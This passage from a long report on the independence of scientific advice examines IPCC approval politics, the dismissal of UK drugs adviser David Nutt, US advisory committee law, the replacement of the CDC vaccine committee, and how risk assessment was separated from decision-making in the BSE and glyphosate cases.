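The row on cumulative emissions concerns the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed budget for any temperature limit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the IPCC's work, recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it at the 2013 session on physical science, and that it was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of the resistance and had prepared their text sentence by sentence to withstand it. The passage survived and nearly doubled in length, though length is a crude measure because delegates can also lengthen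 a passage by adding qualifications.

The subject of a text alone does not seem to decide whether governments approve it. The two boxes both dealt with the climate convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but governments approved one in March 2014 after long discussion and deleted the other that autumn. Mach and colleagues think that how the chairs run a session matters a good deal. They are unsure which way cause and effect run in the worst sessions. Tension may lead to deletions, but authors who rewrite a draft heavily before the plenary may also cause the tension, since delegates then have no time to study the unfamiliar text.

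### Two disputes over the full report

Governments do not go through the underlying report line by line, and both of the best-known attacks on the IPCC's integrity concerned that report.

At a plenary in Madrid in November 1995, governments discussed whether people had caused the warming already observed, the subject of Chapter 8 of the physical science report. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a firm statement, and the session settled on the sentence that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". After the meeting Ben Santer, the climate scientist who led the chapter, revised it to address comments from governments and reviewers and to make it consistent with the summary. He dropped its closing section and some sentences expressing doubt, including a statement that no study had yet clearly attributed the changes to greenhouse gases.

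In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of energy and car companies, made the same charge. Santer and dozens of colleagues answered that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length, that the changes had made it clearer, and that they had followed the rules. The IPCC's leaders backed them.

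Santer was probably right on all these points. But the rules did not say clearly what authors could change at that stage, and nobody had published a list of the changes, so critics could describe ordinary editing as a cover-up. The procedure was also odd because a summary should follow its report, and here an author had edited the report partly to match a summary that governments had negotiated. The present rules still allow this, but after acceptance authors may make only minor editorial corrections and changes needed for consistency with the summary, and the IPCC must list the consistency changes in writing.

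The second dispute was about a mistake in the 2007 report on impacts, which stated that Himalayan glaciers could very probably disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by an environmental group and had no sound research behind it. It appeared in a regional chapter, not in the summary. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, when critics were already exploiting emails that hackers had taken from climate scientists. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts how these events led the IPCC to change its procedures.

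The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. In August 2010, its committee reported that the assessment process had been successful overall but recommended many changes. It wanted editors to make sure that authors dealt with reviewers' objections, because a reviewer had questioned the glacier claim before publication. It found that the impacts report had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. It recommended a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee, and asked that governments submit written comments on the summaries before the plenary.

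Several of these reforms have lasted. The conflict-of-interest committee met in February 2026, reviewed the declarations of the IPCC's elected scientists and found no conflicts. But line-by-line approval could not have caught the glacier error, because it does not cover the chapters.

### What the signatures are worth

The strongest evidence in favour of approval is that governments which disliked the findings have endorsed them in increasingly firm terms. In 1995 they agreed that there was a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2001 they called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 very likely. In 2013 they called it extremely likely that people had been the main cause, and in 2021 they agreed that human influence was "unequivocal". Saudi Arabia or another oil exporter could have held up any of these sentences. A delegate who has spent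 a night negotiating a finding can't easily dismiss it at a treaty conference as one group's opinion.

The sessions also correct an imbalance in who writes the text. According to *The Politics of Approval*, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments, and the US, Germany and the UK supplied over a third. In the plenary, developing countries can contest how those authors framed a question. When they objected to sorting countries by income, they were defending an interest, but the choice of categories was not purely scientific either.

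Critics reply that consensus makes the text vague. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a former lead author of an IPCC health chapter, suggests that rounds of comments from experts and governments lead scientists to avoid clear statements. Mach and colleagues tested a related claim, that the process makes summaries hard to read, and mostly rejected it. On several measures, the summaries were as readable as those that the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment had produced with professional editors. Most used more abstract words, however, and during approval some became easier to read while others became harder. Readability scores do not measure vagueness, since a sentence can be easy to read and say very little.

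Deletion is a more serious weakness than vagueness. Readers can see that a sentence is vague, but nobody reading the 233 words on international cooperation would guess that there were originally 677. The authors' power to refuse changes does not protect against deletion, since a shorter text can be entirely consistent with the report. Printing the disagreement, as the 1991 rules allowed, would at least have let readers know that something was missing.

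### From the wording to the timetable

The IPCC also sets its calendar and budget by consensus. Authors cannot refuse these decisions, because the science does not determine when a report should come out. In the current seventh cycle, governments have fought mainly over the calendar and budget.

The cycle began in July 2023. Keating (2026) explains in a *Q&A* for the news site Carbon Brief that governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the synthesis report in 2029, but set no dates for the three working group reports that come before it. They have now failed to set those dates at six sessions in a row. Each time, the sticking point was the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a summit in late 2028 and is meant to guide the next national targets.

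Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished in time for it. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour, eases the review burden and lets more countries take part.

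By October 2026 delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets them out. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. They differ over the reports on impacts and on mitigation, which bear most directly on who should pay and who should cut emissions. The fastest schedule would finish the mitigation report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Bomzan writes for Third World Network, an NGO whose coverage favours the slower side, but fairly points out that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedule, two of the three reports would miss that phase and could inform only the political stage that follows.

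The countries asking for more time may be sincere, or may want to keep awkward findings out of the stocktake, and their motives may differ. Their complaints about capacity have some basis. When the IPCC moved its December session online, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* (2026) on that session, that fewer than ten had managed to take part. In Bangkok in March, several countries on the other side made the same argument, objecting to negotiating the schedule because many small island states had not expected it on the agenda and had stayed at home.

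The Earth Negotiations Bulletin has reporters in the closed meetings, and its *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) also describes attempts in Bangkok to extend government control to other documents. Saudi Arabia, with India's support, asked the physical science group to delete an annex on a climate tipping points workshop from its progress report, and argued that annexing such proceedings would require line-by-line approval. The IPCC's legal officer answered that progress reports are not IPCC products and carry no endorsement. The annex stayed, and Saudi Arabia refused to take note of the report.

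Governments disagreed even about their own minutes. Germany and France wanted the records of past sessions to name the countries that had spoken. Saudi Arabia opposed giving the number of speakers on each side, and India argued that numbers were irrelevant in a body that works by consensus. The panel put off approving the records of three sessions. A government that uses its veto faces much milder consequences if the official record does not name it.

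### Money and the United States

The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, and in 2024 and 2025 it spent more than it received. Its secretariat told the Bangkok session that the panel would run out of cash by the end of 2028 at the current rate. Sweden and South Korea promised to give more.

In January 2026, President Trump ordered the US, long one of the IPCC's largest contributors, to withdraw from the panel and dozens of other international bodies. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) linked the pressure on the panel's budget to that decision. The IPCC has no treaty of its own to leave, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin still gave the membership as 195 countries in March. In practice, withdrawal means that the US government takes no part and sends no money. The Bulletin's account of the timetable debate names dozens of countries but not the US. Individual Americans remain, including Kate Calvin,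 who co-chairs the working group on mitigation.

The withdrawal also shows that a government's approval commits the officials who were in the room, but a later administration can ignore it with little consequence. US delegates joined the consensus on all the summaries of the sixth assessment between 2021 and 2023. After the climate summit in November 2026, Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. No UN climate group had done this, as Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*. Trump was probably distorting the same revision of scenarios as he had earlier in the year.

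The dispute over dates had spread to the budget, because some countries rejected spending plans that seemed to assume a schedule they opposed. Saudi Arabia had said in March that putting off the timetable risked leaving the budget unapproved, which could be heard as a forecast or as a threat. Scientists had also seen the problem coming, and working group co-chairs were already asking for assurance that they could plan an authors' meeting for early 2027, according to executive committee minutes published by the IPCC (2026).

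The October session in Addis Ababa was supposed to settle both questions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes a week of fraught disagreement, after which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks without a schedule or a budget. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports. In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable, covered in Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026).

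The danger was immediate because the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has without an agreed budget. Delegates met again online in early December and reached a deal early on the 4th. The deal covers only 2027, and Carbon Brief later called it a partial budget. Delegates left the timetable for a session in Singapore in March 2027.

The IPCC's press release announced that the panel could "continue its work on all planned products" and quoted Skea, who was encouraged by the "constructive tone" of the talks. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, had told Le Figaro the release was optimistic and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Skea called the deal a "severe compromise". Basu's article, published the day after the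 deal, followed the press release in reporting that the agreement cleared the way for all the planned reports.

Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on a schedule by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have already got it, without persuading the other governments or changing the text of the reports.

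## Independent expert committees: appointment, dismissal and the right to publish

IPCC delegates have to argue for each change of wording in front of other governments. A minister can influence a national committee's assessment with much less effort by choosing its members, and may also write its question and set its publication date. Governments get much of their scientific advice from committees of outside experts, and people tend to call such a committee independent if its members have jobs elsewhere and no official edits its report, even when a minister has controlled all three.

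### Six powers over a committee

Appointment matters most because a government can usually find a few well-qualified people who hold the view it prefers on a disputed subject. Whoever picks the members can therefore decide much of the committee's answer in advance. This also applies to international bodies, including the UN's AI panel, whose members the General Assembly appoints.

The power to dismiss mainly affects the members who keep their seats. A member with a fixed term who can be removed only for misconduct can annoy a minister without risking dismissal. A member whom the minister can dismiss at will has to consider that risk each time, and colleagues learn from what happens to the first person who speaks out.

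A committee's advice also depends on who sets its questions and who employs its secretariat. If a ministry asks only whether an AI model passed a fixed set of tests, the members may have no reason to report a danger that the tests don't cover. Committee members usually meet a few times a year, so the staff search the literature, draft the text and arrange the meetings. In Britain the department that wants the advice normally supplies these staff, and the Government Office for Science's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) treats operational support as the sponsoring organisation's responsibility.

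A committee that needs permission to publish can lose its influence if its report is delayed by a few months, much as the IPCC's reports may come too late for the global stocktake. If a committee prints notes of dissent, a member who disagrees can put that on record and stay. Otherwise the member must sign or resign, and outsiders can't tell a unanimous report from one that half the members disliked.

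An official who lacks one power over an expert committee can often use another. A minister who cannot delay its report may be able to replace its members or, failing that, stop asking for their opinion.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

A 1971 Act of Parliament created Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises on how harmful drugs are and which legal class each belongs in, from A (the heaviest penalties) to C. Ministers must consult it before they change a drug's class, but they may reject its advice. They did so in 2008 and 2009, when they moved cannabis up from class C to class B and refused to move ecstasy down from class A.

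David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at the University of Bristol, chaired the council. In a lecture at King's College London he said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. Corbyn (2009), in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, reported that the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, removed him on 30 October 2009, and that Johnson's predecessor had already reprimanded Nutt for his remarks. Johnson said he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice. Laurance (2009), in *Sacked*, reported that Nutt replied by accusing the government of "misleading" the public about drugs.

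Johnson's defence was that nobody could advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. This argument has some merit, because the right class for cannabis depends partly on what a society wants its criminal law to do, not only on scientific questions such as how often the drug causes psychosis. Nutt was criticising ministers' decisions as well as reporting evidence. But Parliament had given the council the job of advising on classes, and on cannabis Nutt was largely repeating in public what the council had already told the government in writing.

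*Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that two members resigned within days and that the government ordered an inquiry into how the council should work in future. Johnson then met the 28 who remained, and three more left the same day, according to a press report reposted by Cannabis NI as *Three more members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. Most stayed, the council found a new chair, and it has advised governments of both main parties since. Nutt set up an unofficial rival committee. In 2010 he and two colleagues ranked drugs by harm in a Lancet paper, with alcohol at the top.

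In this case nobody had altered a report, and the council's advice on cannabis stayed public. A safeguard that protected only the text would have fully succeeded, yet other scientific advisers in Whitehall would still have learned that repeating published advice could get them dismissed.

### What the UK principles bind ministers to

Leading scientists, including the president of the Royal Society, pressed the government for rules. Their draft had headings such as "academic freedom" and "proper consideration of advice", and Times Higher Education's *Principled stand* praised it as a short and cogent code of practice for ministers. The government published its version, *Principles of scientific advice to government*, on 24 March 2010. It is about a page and a half long.

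Under these principles, ministers should not interfere politically with advisers' work. They should not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before publication. They should publish it unless there is an overriding reason not to, such as national security. The committee sets the publication date after discussing it with the government. A minister who means to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and should then explain the decision in public and "accurately represent the evidence". A minister may therefore overrule a committee but not misdescribe its findings. Advisers may speak to the press and publish their research. They may also publicly state advice that conflicts with government policy, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

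Under another clause, government and advisers should not "act to undermine mutual trust". In an earlier draft, they were also to "work together to reach a shared position". Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that the government dropped that phrase but kept the clause on trust, even though more than 40 eminent scientists had signed a letter of protest in February.

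The principles probably would not have prevented Nutt's dismissal. He could have cited the right to state advice that conflicts with policy, but Johnson could have cited the clause on mutual trust, which more or less describes losing confidence in an adviser. The principles contain no rule on who appoints advisers, on what grounds a minister may dismiss them, who sets a committee's questions or whether it publishes dissent. Every duty on ministers is worded as "should". An adviser with a grievance takes it to the department's chief scientific adviser and then, if it is serious, to the government's chief scientific adviser, both of whom work for the government.

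They also leave out anyone the government employs, such as civil servants who give scientific advice. That gap matters for AI because the UK's main source of official AI test results, AISI, is part of a government department.

The UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) called for the principles to go into the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct that the prime minister enforces. The 2010 edition of the Code told ministers to "have regard" to them. A year later Parliament changed the drugs council's founding law and removed the requirement that its members include people with experience of medicine, chemistry and several other named fields, which gave ministers more freedom over whom to appoint.

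### How the US Federal Advisory Committee Act works

American law takes almost the opposite approach. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, as The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda* explains. The Act regulates the committee itself, and outsiders can sue over a breach, but it has few rules on how politicians should treat the committee's advice.

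An agency that wants a group of outsiders to advise it must first file a charter, which sets out the committee's purpose and lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its views and in relation to the committee's work. The appointing official must not inappropriately influence the advice. Meetings are announced in advance and are open to the public, with some exceptions, and the committee's papers and minutes are available for inspection. A federal official must approve each agenda and attend each meeting, and can adjourn it.

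| Power | UK principles | US Federal Advisory Committee Act |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing members | no rule | agency chooses, subject to fair balance |
| Dismissing members | no rule, apart from "mutual trust" | no rule |
| Setting the questions | no rule | agency, through the charter and agendas |
| Employing the staff | no rule | agency |
| Publishing | public by default; committee chooses the date | open meetings and records, with exceptions |
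| Printing dissent | no rule | minutes of the discussion, but no right to a printed dissent |

Neither set of rules protects a member from dismissal. In the US, whoever appointed a member can dismiss them at any time without cause, unless another law provides otherwise.

### The climate working group

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked five scientists who disputed mainstream climate research to write a report. Their task was to give a "balanced" view and challenge the existing consensus, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. They sent the report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May. The EPA cited it that summer when it proposed to rescind the endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. Federal limits on vehicle emissions depend on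 that finding.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *Complaint* (2025), which the Union of Concerned Scientists joined, alleged that the department had kept the group secret for months, that the public had seen none of its meetings or records except the report, and that every member was there because of their scepticism. The government answered that the Act did not apply because the group had met only to exchange facts or information.

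Judge William Young rejected that defence in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). In his final judgment on 30 January 2026, he declared that the group had been a federal advisory committee all along and had given the department substantive policy advice, as quoted by the plaintiffs in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*.

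The plaintiffs got less than their press release suggests. The department had handed over the group's records by the time of the judgment, and Young was satisfied that this had remedied the injury, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He also dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it. Nobody had to withdraw the report. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, relying mainly on a legal argument about what the Clean Air Act permits.

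The Act exposed how the department had produced the report, but only after the report had been in use for months. More than 85 scientists responded sooner, publishing a rebuttal of over 400 pages in September 2025, about five weeks after the report became public.

### Replacing the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964, and Congress has written it into several laws. Once the CDC's director adopts an ACIP recommendation, private insurers have to cover that vaccine at no cost to the patient. Medicaid benefits and a programme that buys vaccines for low-income children also depend on the committee's decisions.

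On 9 June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). He named the first replacements two days later. He also shut representatives of medical societies out of the working groups that review the evidence, calling their organisations "special interest groups". The new committee voted to stop recommending the Covid vaccine as routine, to drop flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, and to leave hepatitis B vaccination at birth to individual choice where the mother has tested negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP.

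The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that they would probably win on the main points. Judge Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compares each new member's career with the committee's charter, which calls for expertise in immunisation or vaccine research. Of the fifteen members then serving, only six appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading. Murphy could find no relevant vaccine expertise in six others, including a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. The other three had some arguably relevant experience, but not enough. Murphy did not doubt that many of the members were distinguished in their own fields, but he objected that people without the relevant expertise could not represent a balance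 of views among vaccine experts.

The way Kennedy chose the members also counted against the government. Selecting a member had usually taken about two years, with a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's search took less than four months on the most generous estimate. Officials skipped the usual public notice and gave no reason for departing from the committee's membership plan. The government repealed the federal requirement for agencies to have such plans in December 2025, but ACIP's plan remained in force, and Murphy treated the failure to follow it as strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

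Murphy stayed the January schedule, the appointments of thirteen members and every vote they had taken. The ruling is preliminary, and two points weaken it. Murphy had only the short biographies on the CDC's website to rely on, because the government had filed nothing fuller, and he called the question of irreparable harm a close one.

The 17 dismissed experts did not get their seats back. Murphy refused to pick a committee himself because he held that striking the balance is the agency's job in the first instance, and no new committee has formed since. Raymond (2026) reported in October, in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, that ACIP had not met since the ruling, had cancelled two meetings and would probably cancel a third. A month earlier, the Food and Drug Administration had approved a new flu vaccine that did well in trials with older adults, but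 federal advice on how to use vaccines was at a standstill, as Stobbe (2026) described in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*.

The government may get around the ruling by changing the rules Murphy relied on. Critics warned that a rewritten charter could help Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, runs its own vaccine project and is hardly neutral. But the agency writes the charter, and if it loosens the requirements for members, a judge who applies them will find fewer faults.

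### Should a government choose its own advisers?

Kennedy's department defended the removals on democratic grounds. The previous administration had appointed all 17 members, and the department said that without removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Voters who want a change of policy could fairly object to waiting most of a presidential term for it. Advisers have no electoral mandate, and a committee that helps choose its own future members can come to exclude outsiders.

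The US Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (2026) concedes that courts can enforce the fair balance rule. It argues that they can do so by reviewing a general policy on who may serve, or a decision that relied on an unbalanced committee. It says they cannot review individual appointments, because every association that dislikes a policy would then become "a roving commission over executive appointments". Against the medical groups, the brief also points out that the most far-reaching change, the January schedule, bypassed ACIP entirely, so the committee's membership cannot have caused it.

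The remedy is the weakest part of Murphy's ruling. The government says it wants to appoint new members but expects another lawsuit, and it quotes the medical groups' lawyer promising to "act" if it appoints more members. The groups reply that Kennedy could simply name qualified people. At the appeal hearing in October, the chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and found it hard to see what harm the order addressed. The government has not appealed the parts of the ruling that suspended the new schedule and the votes.

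On the principle, though, the medical groups have the better argument. A health secretary who wants different advice can get it from officials, political allies or a new panel under another name, and then announce the policy as the government's own. The reason to replace ACIP's members instead is that its recommendations have legal force and a reputation. Doctors then receive what is in effect the secretary's decision as the finding of an expert body, and they can't see that a politician chose it. This reinterprets the assessment before it exists, so comparing drafts would not reveal it.

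The government's broadest claim about agency discretion also shows why some outside check is necessary. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy that encouraged people to catch measles by having lunch with someone infected, the government's lawyer thought that even this would be a matter for the agency's discretion.

### Name, members or procedure

ACIP kept its legal authority after June 2025 but lost much of its standing with doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule that August. Kennedy warned the same day that the law's protection against injury claims did not cover recommendations that diverged from the CDC's list. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii began issuing joint vaccine advice, and a group of north-eastern states did much the same. The health insurers' trade association announced that its members would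 keep covering every vaccine ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025 until the end of 2026. Insurers would save money by covering fewer vaccines, at least in the short run, so this commitment is better evidence of their confidence in the earlier recommendations than a statement of support would be.

The substitutes for the original committee have lasted but have not replaced it. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) reported in October that professional societies had been trying to do ACIP's job for more than a year. In November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), in the infectious disease doctors' magazine IDSA Reporter, quoted a specialist who recommended using other sources to check whether to believe what the CDC publishes. These reactions came from medical professionals, several of whose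 societies were suing Kennedy. Some parents had distrusted the old committee for years and may well have preferred the new one. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair, filed a brief in the case disputing the safety of many of the vaccines.

Kennedy replaced the members and abandoned the selection procedure in the same week, so it is impossible to tell from his case whether doctors missed the members or the procedure more. The two are easier to separate in the British case, because the drugs council kept its name and procedure and lost only its chair and a handful of members. Ministers went on consulting it. But Nutt also kept an audience without any official title, which suggests that experts who already know a scientist's work keep listening to that scientist after he loses his post.

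A parent or an insurance lawyer can't rate a vaccinologist's research, but can find out whether a committee advertised its vacancies and met in public. Judge Murphy was in the same position, and he could rule on the missing procedure without deciding who was right about vaccines. Procedure seems to count for less when an agency adds it afterwards. The Energy Department released the climate group's records and satisfied Judge Young, but the Environmental Defense Fund still called the EPA's proposal "forever tainted" because the five members were the same people Wright had chosen.

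## Separating those who assess from those who decide or sell

Chris Wright chose the five scientists whose climate report then supported a repeal his government wanted. The usual remedy for such conflicts of interest is a firewall, a rule or structure that separates assessors from anyone with a stake in the answer. Food authorities, intelligence services and banks have all tried versions of it, mostly after a scandal.

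### Assessing a risk and managing it

The standard account of where to draw the line between assessment and decision is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The Council advises the US government on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences. American agencies spent the 1970s deciding which suspected carcinogens to restrict, and manufacturers complained that officials who wanted a ban were distorting the science to get one. One proposal was to move the assessments from the regulators to a central scientific body.

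The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause a harm such as cancer, how the harm increases with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in. They then combine these findings to estimate the expected harm and the uncertainty in that estimate. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, and cost, practicality and politics are legitimate considerations in that decision.

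The committee told agencies to keep assessment and decision-making conceptually separate, so that readers could see which statements were findings and which were choices. But it advised against putting them in separate institutions. Most disputes came from gaps in the data, which reorganizing would not fill, and assessors who never spoke to regulators might not address the regulators' questions.

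Critics object that policy enters an assessment long before anyone decides anything. Suppose that 10% of laboratory rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and that people take in a hundredth of a unit. No experiment can measure the effect of so small a dose, because it would need far too many rats. If assessors assume that people are as sensitive as rats and that risk falls in proportion to the dose, they get

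$$\text{risk} = 0.10 \times \frac{0.01}{100} = 0.00001$$

or one extra cancer for every 100,000 people exposed. If they assume that the body repairs any damage from doses below one unit, the answer is zero. For carcinogens, US agencies have generally assumed the straight line, because they would rather overestimate a cancer risk than miss one. That is a reasonable preference, but it is a preference about policy, and it sits inside the half of the process that carries the label of science. The 1983 committee knew this, and its answer was to make agencies publish guidelines on their default assumptions.

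The choice of question has a similar effect. An agency that assesses chemicals one at a time will never learn what a mixture does.

A later National Research Council committee, working at the request of the Environmental Protection Agency, took up these objections in *Science and Decisions* (2009). It kept the conceptual distinction but brought decision makers in at the start. Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008) describes the three phases the committee proposed. First, officials and assessors identify the options for dealing with a hazard and the analyses that could distinguish them. Then the assessors carry out the analyses and check whether the results allow a choice. Finally, officials compare the benefits of the options. The committee also wanted agencies to state their defaults openly, including unnoticed ones such as treating a chemical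 with no data as if it had no risk.

Inviting managers to help frame the question is a good way to keep assessments relevant, but it does less to protect them from influence. The committee warned that managers' preferences must not sway the result, yet managers can still affect it by helping to decide which options are assessed. If a ban isn't on the list, for example, nobody will work out what a ban would achieve.

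### Mad cow disease

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food promoted farming and the food industry, and was also responsible for the safety of what they produced. In late 1986 government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1988 ministers set up a working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. The following year it judged that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

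For years, ministers and officials told the public that British beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The variant has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers, and that most of those responsible came out of it with credit. It also found that ministers had not lied. They believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, in a passage that a minister quoted to the House of Commons (Hansard, 2000). When the truth came out, Phillips wrote, the public "felt that they had been betrayed".

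The inquiry also found that officials went on citing the working party's report as a scientific finding that the risk was remote, while Southwood's warning about extremely serious implications was overlooked. Farmers Weekly's *BSE* (2000) also reported criticism that the working party should itself have pointed out the possible risk from cattle that were incubating the disease but not yet ill, and that the government's presentation of its ban on cattle offal in human food played down the ban's importance for human health.

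A firewall might not have prevented any of this. Southwood's working party consisted of outside scientists, and its caveat disappeared anyway. The Department of Health did not have to please farmers, but The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances* recounts that the department worried the offal ban would create a public scare, and that the agriculture ministry decided on the ban without the department. Dividing responsibility between institutions can also slow them both down. The same article quotes the inquiry's finding that poor collaboration between the two departments had delayed another protective measure by months.

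The joint mandate did destroy the value of the ministry's reassurance. When a ministry that promotes beef also vouches for its safety, shoppers can't tell whether the statement is based on science or meant to sell beef, and after 1996 few people gave the ministry the benefit of the doubt. Britain responded by creating the Food Standards Agency. A year later, the trade site Just Food credited the agency with providing the independent and straightforward advice that had been missing during the crisis.

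### The European Food Safety Authority and glyphosate

The European Union went further than the Red Book recommended and put assessment in a separate institution. The European Commission had previously run its own scientific committees on food. A law of January 2002 created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), with its own legal identity, budget and staff, and moved the work there. EFSA's outside experts must declare their interests, and EFSA must publish their opinions with any minority views. The Commission cannot edit these opinions. The Commission and the member states still make the decisions, including whether to ban a product, and may weigh other legitimate factors besides the science.

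The dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, severely tested this arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The disagreement came partly from differences in method. The cancer agency relied on published research and included studies of the commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. EFSA considered glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies that the manufacturers had paid for.

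Before EFSA reaches its own conclusion on a pesticide, the manufacturer submits an application, a member state drafts an assessment of it, and EFSA reviews the draft with other countries' experts. Germany drafted the glyphosate assessment, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment produced much of the 4,300-page report. Two years later, Neslen (2017) revealed in *EU Report On Weedkiller Safety Copied Text From Monsanto Study* that pages of the report were identical to the manufacturer's application.

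According to Greenpeace, which was campaigning against the weedkiller, EFSA replied that the report was not its own work. Greenpeace pointed out that the other national authorities, the Commission and EFSA had all reviewed the German text, and none had commented on the copying. It conceded that the German institute had disclosed copying the descriptions of unpublished industry studies. Its complaint was about something more serious, that the official assessment also included the company's appraisal of *independent* research.

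This does not show that EFSA was wrong about cancer. The European Chemicals Agency, a separate body, twice declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen, most recently in May 2022. But the separation between EFSA and the Commission, which protected the assessors from politicians, did not stop the company seeking approval from supplying some of the wording.

Politicians also found the arrangement convenient. In questions published by the European Parliament, members asked why the Commission insisted that it had to follow EFSA's lead when a court had ruled that it did not. If the Commission treats a scientific opinion as an order, it avoids defending its own decision, and opponents have an incentive to attack the scientists.

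More than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and change how the EU approves pesticides. The EU responded with a law, in force since 2021, under which companies' safety studies are normally published. Four countries shared the drafting for the next glyphosate review, which, according to EFSA, included consultations with the public and the member states. The review took so long that the Commission had to extend the old approval by a year. Member states then failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years, in November 2023 according to EFSA.

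EFSA survived and its finding stood, but many who disliked the finding never accepted it. The reforms probably did more for EFSA's credibility than the original separation did, because they let outsiders check the evidence.

### Iraq's weapons: the American estimate

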